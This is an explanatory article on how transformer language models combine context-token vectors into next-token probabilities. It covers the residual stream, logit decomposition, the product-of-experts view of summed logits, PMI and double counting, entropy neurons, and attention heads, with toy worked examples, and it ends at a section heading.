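# How the vectors of several context tokens combine in a transformer to predict the next token

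## How a transformer turns a context into next-token probabilities

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a word fragment or a symbol, and the text so far is the context. Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that represents each token of the context as a vector (a list of numbers). A transformer builds one final vector from the vectors of the whole context and scores every possible next token against it. To produce a paragraph, software runs the model, picks one token, appends it to the context and repeats.

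The running example is a prompt from *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024): "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Given this prompt, Pythia-2.8b, an open model with about 2.8 billion parameters (learned numbers), scored "Italy" higher than any other token in its vocabulary.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer name such as "Colosseum" may take several. Vocabularies have grown. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens, according to *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 for two much newer open models.

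The model then looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 2,880 in gpt-oss-120b. These numbers are set during training and do not depend on the context, so "of" has the same embedding in "the country of" as in "tired of".

Token embeddings carry no information about word order, so the model has to get it another way. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes. Many newer models, including gpt-oss, instead use rotary position embeddings, which add nothing to the token's embedding. The model computes how much weight to give each earlier position by comparing vectors, and rotary embeddings rotate each of these vectors by an angle that depends on its position.

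### The residual stream

Each position now has a starting vector, which the model changes layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Some researchers call it an embedding at every layer, but Elhage and colleagues avoid that word because the vector soon holds information about tokens at other positions.

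A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which copy a weighted mix of information from earlier positions into the current one. The second is a feed-forward layer, a non-linear function that processes each position separately. Each part takes the current vector as input, computes a new vector of the same length, and adds it to the stream. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, and gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers with 64 heads in each. In gpt-oss-120b, the feed-forward part is a "mixture of experts", in which a small router selects 4 of 128 sub-networks for each token and blends their outputs into a single vector.

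Because every step is an addition, the vector at the end is a plain sum:

h = e + (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_L) + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L)

Here e is the starting embedding (with the position vector, in models that add one), a₁ to a_L are the attention outputs of the L layers, and m₁ to m_L are the feed-forward outputs. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this form for the final vector. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, use the same additive updates for models of up to 32 billion parameters. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so its sum has 25 terms. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer each add their output independently, so the same sum can also be split into 157 terms: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 feed-forward outputs.

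A transformer does not predict the next token by adding up the embeddings of all the words in the context and finding the token nearest to the total. If it did, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" would lead to identical predictions, since they contain the same words. Adding GPT-2's position vectors would not change this, because both totals would include the same five words and the same five positions.

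The formula for h contains only one raw embedding, that of the last token, which is "of" in the Colosseum prompt. The prediction comes from the residual stream at this position, which starts with no information about Italy, countries or buildings. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers. It could predict the next token only from the present one, so at best it could learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Such a model would give the same probabilities after "The Colosseum is in the country of" as after "I am tired of".

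Information from other tokens reaches a position only through attention, after earlier layers have processed it. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the words "country of" don't affect the vector at "Colosseum". Chughtai and colleagues, building on earlier work, describe early feed-forward layers that add many known facts about a subject to the vector at the subject's last token. When an attention head in a later layer copies from that position to "of", it copies from this enriched vector, which may differ greatly from the token's initial embedding.

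### From the final vector to scores

To predict the next token, the model compares h with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors form the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while gpt-oss uses separate ones.

The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For (7, 1) and (2, 1), the dot product is 7 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 15. A dot product is large and positive when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

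Before the comparison, the model normalises h so that the scores don't grow with the vector's length. The gpt-oss models use root mean square normalisation, which divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. If h were (7, 1), the average square would be (49 + 1) / 2 = 25 and its root 5, so the normalised vector would be (1.4, 0.2). The model then multiplies each entry by a learned scale, which this example omits. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average of the entries first and adds a learned offset at the end.

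The dot product of the normalised h with a token's unembedding vector is that token's logit, its raw score:

logit(w) = norm(h) · u_w

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, and divides each result by the total over the whole vocabulary:

probability(w) = exp(logit(w)) / sum of exp(logit(v)) over all tokens v

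The results are all positive and add up to one. The figures below use the normalised vector (1.4, 0.2) and an invented vocabulary of three tokens.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Cosine | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | 72% |
| Albania | (1, 3) | 2 | 0.45 | 27% |
| tennis | (−1, 2) | −1 | −0.32 | 1% |

The cosine column measures only direction. Cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Two vectors overlap when their cosine is not zero, which means that adding some of one to a third vector also changes that vector's dot product with the other. A logit depends on length as well as direction. If training had made Albania's vector twice as long, (2, 6), its cosine would still be 0.45, but its logit would be 4, higher than Italy's.

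Real models have far more than two dimensions, but far fewer dimensions than vocabulary tokens. There are about 70 tokens per dimension in gpt-oss and about 65 in the smallest GPT-2. A space can't hold more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so many unembedding vectors must overlap, and a push towards one token is usually also a small push towards or away from others. Superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, also leads to overlap inside the model. By contrast, Lombardo and colleagues used the cosine to compare each layer's update with the stream it joined, and found the two roughly perpendicular in eight models. Most of what a layer adds therefore goes in a new direction rather than stretching or shrinking the vector already there.

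### Splitting a score into parts

Since h is a sum, so is every logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, uses this to apply the unembedding to each component's output separately and then add the results. In the toy example, suppose that h = (7, 1) came from an embedding of (1, −2), attention outputs totalling (4, 1) and feed-forward outputs totalling (2, 2). We divide each by 5, as the normalisation does, and take dot products. Italy's logit of 3 consists of 0 from the embedding, 1.8 from attention and 1.2 from the feed-forward layers. Albania's logit of 2 consists of −1, 1.4 and 1.6 from the same sources. Italy has the higher logit even though the feed-forward outputs alone favour Albania.

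Normalisation complicates the arithmetic because the divisor depends on the whole of h. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) treats the divisor as a scaling factor that applies equally to every term. This splits the model's logit exactly, but it does not give the logit the model would have computed without one of the components. Removing the feed-forward outputs from the example changes h to (5, −1) and lowers the divisor from 5 to about 3.6. Italy's logit is then 2.5, whereas subtracting the feed-forward contribution from the original logit would give 1.8. In a real model, later layers would also receive different inputs and compute different outputs.

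The plain sum describes GPT-2, Pythia and gpt-oss, but some models from 2026 depart from it. DeepSeek's V4 models widen the residual stream to four parallel vectors and mix them at every layer with matrices that depend partly on the input (DeepSeek, 2026). Another design, Attention Residuals, feeds each layer a weighted average of the starting embedding and all earlier layer outputs. A softmax sets the weights from the content of those outputs, whereas the usual residual stream gives every output the same weight (*Depth Memory*, 2026). Kimi's 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 is built on this method, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a version that first sums the outputs within blocks of eight layers. These models still add vectors, but the weights vary from one text to the next, so an analyst has to record them before splitting a logit into parts.

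### Probabilities and the chosen token

The model outputs the full list of probabilities, and ordinary software then chooses one token from it. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, which is "Italy" in the toy example. Under sampling, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about 27 runs in 100 would continue with "Albania", even though the vectors, logits and probabilities would be identical in every run.

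A surprising word in a model's text may come from sampling an unlikely token, so the word alone is weak evidence of what the context favoured. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but its output doesn't show how close the top tokens were in probability. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that numerical precision alone can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. The logits and probabilities are therefore better evidence than the generated text of how context tokens combine.

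For the Colosseum prompt, Chughtai and colleagues found "Italy" ranked first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third, with "Egypt" fourteenth, "Greece" sixteenth, "ancient" thirty-fourth and "ruins" ninety-eighth. Albania, Egypt and Greece are countries that don't contain the Colosseum, while "Rome" and "ruins" are related to it but aren't countries. Each part of the prompt allows many next tokens. "Of" can precede almost any noun, "country of" fits every country, and "Colosseum" suits a city, a period, a type of building or a country. How, then, do vectors that are each compatible with so many tokens add up to give "Italy" the highest score?

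## What adding scores does to the probabilities

A transformer adds up contributions to get each logit, and the softmax then raises e to the power of the total. Since exp(a + b) equals exp(a) × exp(b), adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. A token can therefore have the highest total without having the highest score in any single contribution.

### From sums to products

Take two contributions to the logits, a and b, each a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary. Applying the softmax to each list alone would give two probability distributions:

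softmax(a)_w = exp(a_w) / Z_a

softmax(b)_w = exp(b_w) / Z_b

Z_a and Z_b are the totals over the vocabulary that make the probabilities add up to one. The model computes neither of these distributions. It adds the lists first and applies the softmax once, with a total Z:

softmax(a + b)_w = exp(a_w) × exp(b_w) / Z = (Z_a × Z_b / Z) × softmax(a)_w × softmax(b)_w

The factor in brackets is the same for every token, so it has no effect on how tokens compare with each other. In short,

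softmax(a + b) ∝ softmax(a) × softmax(b)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To combine two contributions, multiply their probabilities token by token, then rescale the products so that they add up to one. The identity extends to any number of contributions, as long as the final normalisation divides them all by the same factor.

Suppose a context contains the words "Russian" and "river", and information from each reaches the last position as a separate contribution. This example uses a vocabulary of only four tokens and invented logits.

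| | Logits | Volga | Moscow | Thames | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" alone | 3, 4, 0, 0 | 26% | 71% | 1% | 1% |
| "river" alone | 3, 0, 4, 0 | 26% | 1% | 71% | 1% |
| Average of the two probability distributions | none | 26% | 36% | 36% | 1% |
| Average of the logits | 3, 2, 2, 0 | 56% | 21% | 21% | 3% |
| Sum of the logits | 6, 4, 4, 0 | 79% | 11% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Sum, plus 2 for Volga | 8, 4, 4, 0 | 96% | 2% | 2% | 0.03% |

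With "Russian" alone, the most probable next token is Moscow, and with "river" alone, it is Thames. Volga comes second in both cases, but adding the logits puts it first, with a probability of 79%. "Russian" makes Moscow e (about 2.7) times as probable as Volga, while "river" makes Volga e³ (about 20) times as probable as Moscow. Together they make Volga e³/e = e² (about 7.4) times as probable as Moscow.

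Averaging the two probability distributions instead leaves Volga at 26%, behind both rivals at 36%, because a high probability in one distribution makes up for a low one in the other. Attention heads also compute weighted averages, but of vectors before the softmax rather than probabilities after it. Averaging the logits, like adding them, puts Volga first, but with a probability of only 56%.

A product is small if any of its factors is close to zero, so a token usually gets a high probability only if no contribution makes it very unlikely. But a high enough logit from one context token can make up for a low one from another. If "river" gave the Thames a logit of 7 instead of 4, the Thames would have a total of 7 against the Volga's 6 and a probability of 70%, even though "Russian" alone gives it about 1%.

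"Very low" means low compared with other tokens. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the softmax cancels it. "Russian" could contribute (0, 1, −3, −3) instead of (3, 4, 0, 0), and every probability in the example would stay the same. We can therefore describe the contribution either as raising "Volga" and "Moscow" or as lowering "Thames" and "table".

### AND, OR and products of experts

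The idea is older than the transformer. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, studied the skip-gram model, which learns a vector for each word by predicting the words that appear near it. Skip-gram has no attention or feed-forward layers. It applies the softmax directly to the dot products of an input word's vector with a second vector for each possible neighbour. Adding two input vectors adds their dot products, which multiplies the probabilities. Mikolov and colleagues compared this product to logical AND, since a word scores high when both input words make it probable.

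Mikolov and colleagues illustrated the point by adding two vectors and listing the words and phrases whose vectors were closest to the sum. "Vietnam" plus "capital" gave Hanoi first, and "Czech" plus "currency" gave koruna. "Russian" plus "river" gave Moscow first, then Volga River, "upriver" and "Russia". Moscow is a city, so a strict AND would have excluded it. In a sum, a strong association with one word can outweigh a weak association with the other, just as a high enough logit from "river" put the Thames ahead of the Volga. They gave five such examples and no success rate for addition, so their results don't show how reliable it is.

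Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, studied products of experts, which combine several probability models by multiplying their distributions and rescaling the result. A product can be much sharper than the models it combines, because each expert can rule out a different set of possibilities. A mixture, which averages the distributions, can't be sharper than its component models. In Hinton's example of a model of sentences, one expert could check that tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. The product can work well even if each expert gives most of its probability to bad sentences, as long as the experts make different mistakes.

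Hinton also pictured the calculation as every expert drawing an outcome independently, with the result kept only when all the draws match. In the Volga example, "Russian" and "river" would both draw Volga about 6.9% of the time. They would both draw Moscow 0.9% of the time, the Thames another 0.9%, and "table" almost never. The draws would differ in over 90% of attempts, but Volga would account for 79% of the matches.

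*Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the logical comparison for word vectors, starting from an existing proof about AND. Suppose that in every context the probability of a combined meaning, such as "queen", equals the probability of "royal" times the probability of "woman", and that the words' overall frequencies multiply in the same way. If dot products measure how strongly words are associated, the vector for "queen" is then exactly the sum of the vectors for "royal" and "woman".

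For OR, Naito and colleagues assumed that the probabilities add instead. The word "case" can mean a box or an instance, so it should appear wherever either of those words would. They showed that its vector is then approximately the average of the vectors for "box" and "instance", weighted by how frequent each word is. Their version of NOT works only within a chosen category. The opposite of "mother" is "father" among parents, but "daughter" in the relation between parent and child. They subtract the category's average vector from the word's vector, and the opposite word's vector then lies in the reverse direction. All these results depend on assumptions about how often words occur together, and vector arithmetic doesn't match the logical operations when those assumptions fail.

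*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) derives the product rule for attention heads. It uses a simplified transformer with one layer and no final normalisation, and applies the softmax to each head's logits separately. By the same algebra as above, the softmax of the summed logits is the product of the heads' distributions, rescaled to sum to 1. The rule holds for a larger model only if its logits can be written as an exact sum of parts that includes the effects of normalisation.

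These components are less independent than the word "expert" suggests. Training adjusts all parts of a transformer together to improve the final prediction, and does not train any head to predict the next token alone. Karpowicz treats each head's separate distribution as a way of normalising its logits, and that distribution need not be a forecast that the head itself produces. For example, an attention head might lower the logits of a few wrong tokens and leave the rest unchanged. Its separate distribution would look almost useless as a forecast, even if the head were essential to the final prediction.

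The separate distributions also depend on how an analyst divides up the sum. If "Russian" contributed (1, 4, 0, 0) and "river" contributed (5, 0, 4, 0), the total would still be (6, 4, 4, 0) and the model would make the same prediction, but "river" alone would now give Volga 72%. Before claiming that no part of a context favoured the winning token, a researcher has to say which parts they are comparing, such as heads, layers or source words.

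### Two meanings of "more specific"

"Russian" and "river" together may give a more specific prediction than either word alone. "More specific" can mean that the top token changes to one that fits both words, or that the model becomes more certain.

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

H = −sum of p(w) × log p(w) over all tokens w

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability. With four tokens, its maximum is log 4, or about 1.39 nats, which occurs when each token has a probability of 25%.

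In the example, "Russian" and "river" each give a wrong top token alone, with an entropy of 0.71 nats. Adding their logits makes Volga the top token but lowers the entropy only to 0.68 nats, so the prediction is barely more certain. Suppose a third contribution, perhaps from the word "longest" elsewhere in the context, then adds 2 to Volga's logit and nothing to the others. Volga stays the top token, but its probability rises from 79% to 96% and the entropy falls to 0.18 nats.

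Adding contributions can make the distribution flatter when no token scores highly in both. Suppose that neither word raised the score of Volga, so that "Russian" gave (0, 4, 0, 0) and "river" gave (0, 0, 4, 0). Either contribution alone would give its top token a probability of 95%, with an entropy of 0.26 nats. Their sum would give Moscow and the Thames 49% each, and the entropy would triple to 0.78 nats.

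Karpowicz's worked example shows a milder conflict. His toy transformer, with a vocabulary of six tokens, reads "The quick brown". One head adds 1.5 to the logit of "fox" and the other adds 0.6 to that of "dog". The first head alone would give "fox" a probability of 47%, and the two heads together give it 44%. After the model adds the last token's own embedding, which favours repeating "brown", and the feed-forward output, "fox" is still the top token but has only 32%. Hinton's point about sharpness therefore describes what a product can do when its experts favour the same outcome, and the identity doesn't guarantee that every contribution makes the model more certain.

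### When addition is the correct rule

Probability theory gives a condition under which adding logits is exactly the right way to combine evidence.

Let w be the next token and c₁ to c_n the tokens of the context. Bayes' rule gives

p(w | c₁, …, c_n) = p(w) × p(c₁, …, c_n | w) / p(c₁, …, c_n)

Now assume that the context tokens are independent given the next token. For the example, this means that among contexts followed by "Volga", those containing "Russian" are no more and no less likely than the others to contain "river". The same must hold for every other next token. The joint probability then splits into a product:

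p(c₁, …, c_n | w) = p(c₁ | w) × … × p(c_n | w)

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ] = log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]

It is positive when c makes w more probable, zero when c makes no difference and negative when c makes w less probable. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule and substituting gives

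log p(w | c₁, …, c_n) = log p(w) + PMI(w, c₁) + … + PMI(w, c_n) + constant

The constant depends on the context but not on w, so the softmax removes it. The ideal logit is therefore the log of the token's overall frequency plus one PMI term for each context token. If the four tokens in the Volga example were equally frequent overall, and the independence assumption held, 79% would be the correct probability for Volga given the two words.

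The formula includes log p(w) only once. If we multiply the complete predictions from several context words, we include it once for each context word. Suppose one token has an overall frequency of 90% and another 10%, and two context words give no information about which comes next. Each context word alone gives 90% and 10%, which is correct. Multiplying the predictions gives 0.81 and 0.01, or 98.8% and 1.2% after rescaling. The first token's probability rises even though neither context word provided any evidence for it.

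Adding vectors can produce sums of PMI terms only if dot products behave like PMI. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, explained why this is roughly true of word vectors. They modelled text as the output of a topic vector that drifts slowly from word to word, with each word's probability proportional to the exponential of its dot product with the topic. Under further assumptions, including that word vectors point in all directions about equally, they derived

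log p(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ |v_w|² / 2d − log Z

where d is the number of dimensions, Z is a constant and the bars denote a vector's length. Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from the first line leaves only the cross term of the squared sum:

PMI(w, w′) ≈ (v_w · v_w′) / d

Arora and colleagues warned that the error in this last formula can be as large as the PMI, and found larger errors for it in real data.

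The methods used to train word vectors add further errors. Naito and colleagues showed that vectors from two popular methods differ from the PMI formula by terms too large to ignore. Subtracting the average word vector, weighted by word frequency, removed much of the difference. It also improved the AND operation 3.5-fold on a test of whether the right word was among the 100 nearest to the sum. This suggests that unwanted terms, as well as a lack of independence, had weakened the additive pattern. All these results concern word vectors and don't establish that contributions inside a large transformer equal PMI terms.

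### Double counting

Context tokens are rarely independent. "Moscow", "Kremlin" and "Russian" often appear together, so once a reader has seen two of them, the third adds little. The exact formula for two context tokens is

log p(w | c₁, c₂) = log p(w) + PMI(w, c₁) + PMI(w, c₂ | c₁)

The last term measures only what c₂ adds once c₁ is known. If c₂ merely repeats c₁, this term is zero, but a plain sum of PMI terms counts the same evidence twice.

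Suppose the context contains "Russian" twice and the second mention carries no new information. Each mention contributes logits of (3, 4, 0, 0), so the sum is (6, 8, 0, 0). The probability of Moscow rises from 71% to 88%, and the entropy falls from 0.71 to 0.37 nats. The extra confidence comes entirely from the repetition. Averaging the logits would leave Moscow at the correct 71%.

Averaging is therefore right for two exact copies, and adding is right for two independent pieces of evidence. Most pairs of words fall between these cases. The general method, which statisticians call a logarithmic opinion pool, multiplies each source's logits by a weight before adding them. Karpowicz points out that a standard justification for such pools requires the weights to add to one, whereas a transformer gives every contribution a weight of one. If the same evidence appears in m contributions, the sum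 counts it m times. Hinton had a similar problem with separately trained experts. Before multiplying their distributions, he had to raise each one to a fractional power, which shrinks its logits.

Dependence can also cause the opposite error. Two words that are weak evidence separately can be strong evidence as a pair, which a sum of separate terms can't express. For example, Mikolov and colleagues noted that the meanings of "Air" and "Canada" don't easily combine into "Air Canada", the airline.

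The derivation doesn't prove that trained transformers count evidence twice, because it treats each word's contribution as fixed, while a transformer computes its contributions from the whole context. Training penalises the model for being too confident in wrong tokens, so it can reduce the contributions of components that often repeat each other's evidence. But the arithmetic does show that the model must make such an adjustment somewhere for its probabilities to be right.

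### The scale of the logits

Certainty can also change without new evidence. Doubling the summed logits in the Volga example gives (12, 8, 8, 0). Volga's lead over Moscow and the Thames grows from 2 to 4, the same lead that the third contribution gave it, and its probability again rises to 96%. We therefore can't infer from a high probability alone how much in the context supported the token.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to adjust this scale from outside the model, in which software divides every logit by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it, but the order of the tokens stays the same. At a temperature of 2, the summed logits (6, 4, 4, 0) become (3, 2, 2, 0), and the probability of Volga drops to 56%. Averaging the logits of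 two contributions also halves their sum, so it gives the same probabilities as adding them at a temperature of 2.

The final normalisation can have a similar effect inside the model, since its divisor grows with the length of the last vector. Suppose a component adds a vector at right angles to the existing stream and to every unembedding vector. This doesn't directly change any dot product, but it makes the whole vector longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. An added vector about 1.7 times as long as the existing stream would double the total length, because √(1 + 1.7²) is about 2. That would halve every logit and lower Volga's probability from 79% to 56%.

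### Neurons that regulate confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that real models contain components of this kind. A neuron is one unit in a feed-forward layer, and it adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Earlier researchers had noticed a few neurons in GPT-2's final layer whose output vectors were unusually large but barely affected any logit directly. They named these entropy neurons and suspected that the neurons controlled the model's certainty, but hadn't shown how.

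Stolfo and colleagues first found about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small that have almost no effect on the logits after the unembedding. This is surprising because the model has far more tokens than dimensions, so it might be expected to use every dimension to tell tokens apart. They also found that entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions.

Stolfo and colleagues then tested the role of normalisation on 25,600 tokens of web text. For each neuron, they replaced its activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. They then repeated the test while holding the normalisation's divisor fixed. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it greatly reduced the effect of six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of it.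 These six neurons therefore act mainly by changing the divisor. The team found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

They also studied what one of these neurons does when text repeats itself. They ran GPT-2 Small on 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text followed by a copy of the same tokens. The model became much more certain during the second half, because attention heads called induction heads find the earlier copy and raise the score of the token that came next in it. When the researchers held one entropy neuron at its average level from the first half, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more certain. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

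Stolfo and colleagues found a second group, which they called token frequency neurons. These change the logits directly by amounts proportional to the logarithm of each token's overall frequency, so they adjust the weight of the log p(w) term in the formula for independent evidence. One such neuron in Pythia-410M made the model's predictions less certain and moved them closer to the overall token frequencies. Surprisingly, it did so by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that, on average, the model gave common tokens more probability than their frequency justified. Counting log p(w) several times would produce the same kind of error, but their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

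Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the variable divisor in every normalisation step with a fixed number in all four sizes of GPT-2, training each model a little further after each replacement. On the type of text used for this training, average loss was only 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in models trained further with normalisation intact. The entropy neurons became inactive, as one would expect once they could no longer change the divisor. GPT-2 can therefore predict well without this way of controlling its confidence.

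On The Pile, a large and varied text collection, the largest modified model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original GPT-2 XL. The median losses were almost the same, at 1.09 for the modified model and 1.01 for the original, so a few sequences caused nearly all the increase in average loss. Baroni and colleagues think the modified model was extremely overconfident on these sequences. The problem disappeared when they removed sequences containing tokens absent from the training text. A variable divisor may therefore protect the model on unfamiliar text, although the experiment doesn't show that entropy neurons provide this protection.

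Models trained further to follow instructions often differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the two kinds and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights, so the difference in confidence must come from something else.

*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training, so the model can follow either the prompt or its stored knowledge. Replacing the activations of entropy neurons with their averages made models switch between these sources more often than doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons. Dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change which token scores highest, so if the software always chooses that token, these neurons must do more than rescale the logits uniformly.

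A model can also contain information about its own entropy without using it to control its confidence. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) averaged the internal vectors of an 80-layer model at different levels of output entropy and found that the averages formed an ordered curve. The paper reports that pushing the model's vectors towards different points on this curve during text generation barely changed the output's entropy, but that the model's representation of surprise (how improbable the latest token had been) did affect it.

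## How attention brings several tokens' information together

In the Volga example, "Russian" and "river" each supplied a list of logits at the last position, although both words come earlier in the context. Attention heads carry the information from those words to the last position.

### One head at the last position

Let x_j be the residual stream vector at position j when it enters a layer, and x_T the vector at the last position. A head multiplies x_T by a learned matrix, W_Q, to get a query. It multiplies each x_j by another learned matrix, W_K, to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key is that position's attention score:

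s_j = (W_Q x_T) · (W_K x_j)

Most models also divide the scores by a fixed number. A softmax then turns them into attention weights:

A_j = exp(s_j) / sum of exp(s_i) over all positions i from 1 to T

The attention weights add up to one, like probabilities, but this softmax assigns them to positions in the context rather than to tokens in the vocabulary.

Next, the head multiplies each x_j by a third matrix, W_V, to get a short vector called a value, which often has 64 or 128 entries. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, converts the total back to the length of the residual stream. Since W_V and W_O treat every position alike, we can multiply them into a single matrix, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* calls the OV matrix:

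head output = A_1 W_OV x_1 + A_2 W_OV x_2 + … + A_T W_OV x_T

Taking the dot product with a token's unembedding vector gives the head's direct contribution to that token's logit, apart from the final normalisation:

contribution to logit(w) = sum of A_j × (u_w · W_OV x_j) over all positions j

Each term in this sum comes from one source position. The table below shows an invented head that attends to three positions. Full weight on "Russian" would add (3, 4, 0, 0) to the four logits, full weight on "river" would add (3, 0, 4, 0), and "the" adds nothing.

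| Source | Score | Weight | Volga | Moscow | Thames | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" | 2 | 0.47 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "river" | 2 | 0.47 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| "the" | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |

If nothing else contributed to the logits, Volga would have a probability of 54%.

A token's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. Elhage and colleagues observed that when nothing in the context matches the query, heads often put their weight on a default position, such as the first token. The value vector there is small, so the head adds very little. They therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector when they plot a head's attention.

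### Sources compete, heads add

Within a head, a position can gain attention weight only if others lose it. Suppose the context also contains a comma with a score of 4, and that the head copies nothing from it. The comma gets 78% of the weight, leaving "Russian" and "river" with about 10% each. Volga's logit falls from 2.8 to 0.6, even though neither word's vector, key or value has changed.

This limit doesn't apply across heads, because each head has its own softmax. If one head gave all its weight to "Russian" and another gave all its weight to "river", both lists of logits would count in full and Volga's probability would reach 79%, as before. A single head that divided its weight equally between the two words would add only the average of the two lists, and Volga's probability would reach 56%. Doubling the head's OV matrix would make up the difference, but the head would then also add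 twice as much in contexts that contain only one of the words.

Competition for weight within a head can also prevent double counting. If a head divides all its weight between two identical copies of "Russian", it adds (3, 4, 0, 0), just as it would for one copy. But two heads that both attend to "Russian" would add that vector twice.

Heads can also subtract. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trained tiny models on a simplified version of sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Each training sequence had two different names, then one of them again, and the model had to predict the name that appeared only once. With six names, there were 60 possible sequences. The models had no feed-forward layers or normalisation, and their residual stream had only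 eight dimensions.

With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it was right every time. One head divided its weight almost equally between the first two names, and its output pointed roughly along the sum of their vectors. The other head put about half its weight on the repeated name, and its output pointed roughly along the correct name's vector minus the incorrect one's. If both outputs are equally strong, the incorrect name cancels:

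(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The two heads' roles overlapped somewhat, since the subtracting head's output also had a component along the sum. The training data included all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle new ones. Still, neither head's output alone clearly favoured the right name.

### One layer: skip-trigrams

To see what attention adds, Elhage and colleagues built up from the model with no layers, which learns only which token tends to follow which. They left out feed-forward layers, and ignored normalisation in their equations. With one attention layer, the logits are

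logit(w) = u_w · e_T + sum over heads and positions of A_j × (u_w · W_OV e_j)

where e_j is the embedding of the token at position j, and each head has its own A_j and W_OV. The first term is the model with no layers, which survives inside every larger one. It can now specialise in whatever the heads don't cover.

The other terms involve three tokens: an earlier source token A, the current token B and a possible next token C. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram and write it A … B → C. A and B together determine the attention score, but A alone determines which next tokens C the head makes more likely when it attends to A. Each of these two relationships is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries per table.

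Elhage and colleagues looked up the largest entries. One skip-trigram was "Israel … K → nes", which begins to spell "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Many others copied a word from earlier in the text. For example, the tokenizer might store "Ralph" as one token when a space comes before it, but split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. A head could then attend from "R" to the whole name earlier in the text and raise the score of "alph". By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied. The measure checks whether attending to a token raises that token's own score on average, so a "copying" head may still lower the scores of some tokens it attends to.

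#### Why "keep … in mind" also raises "keep … in bay"

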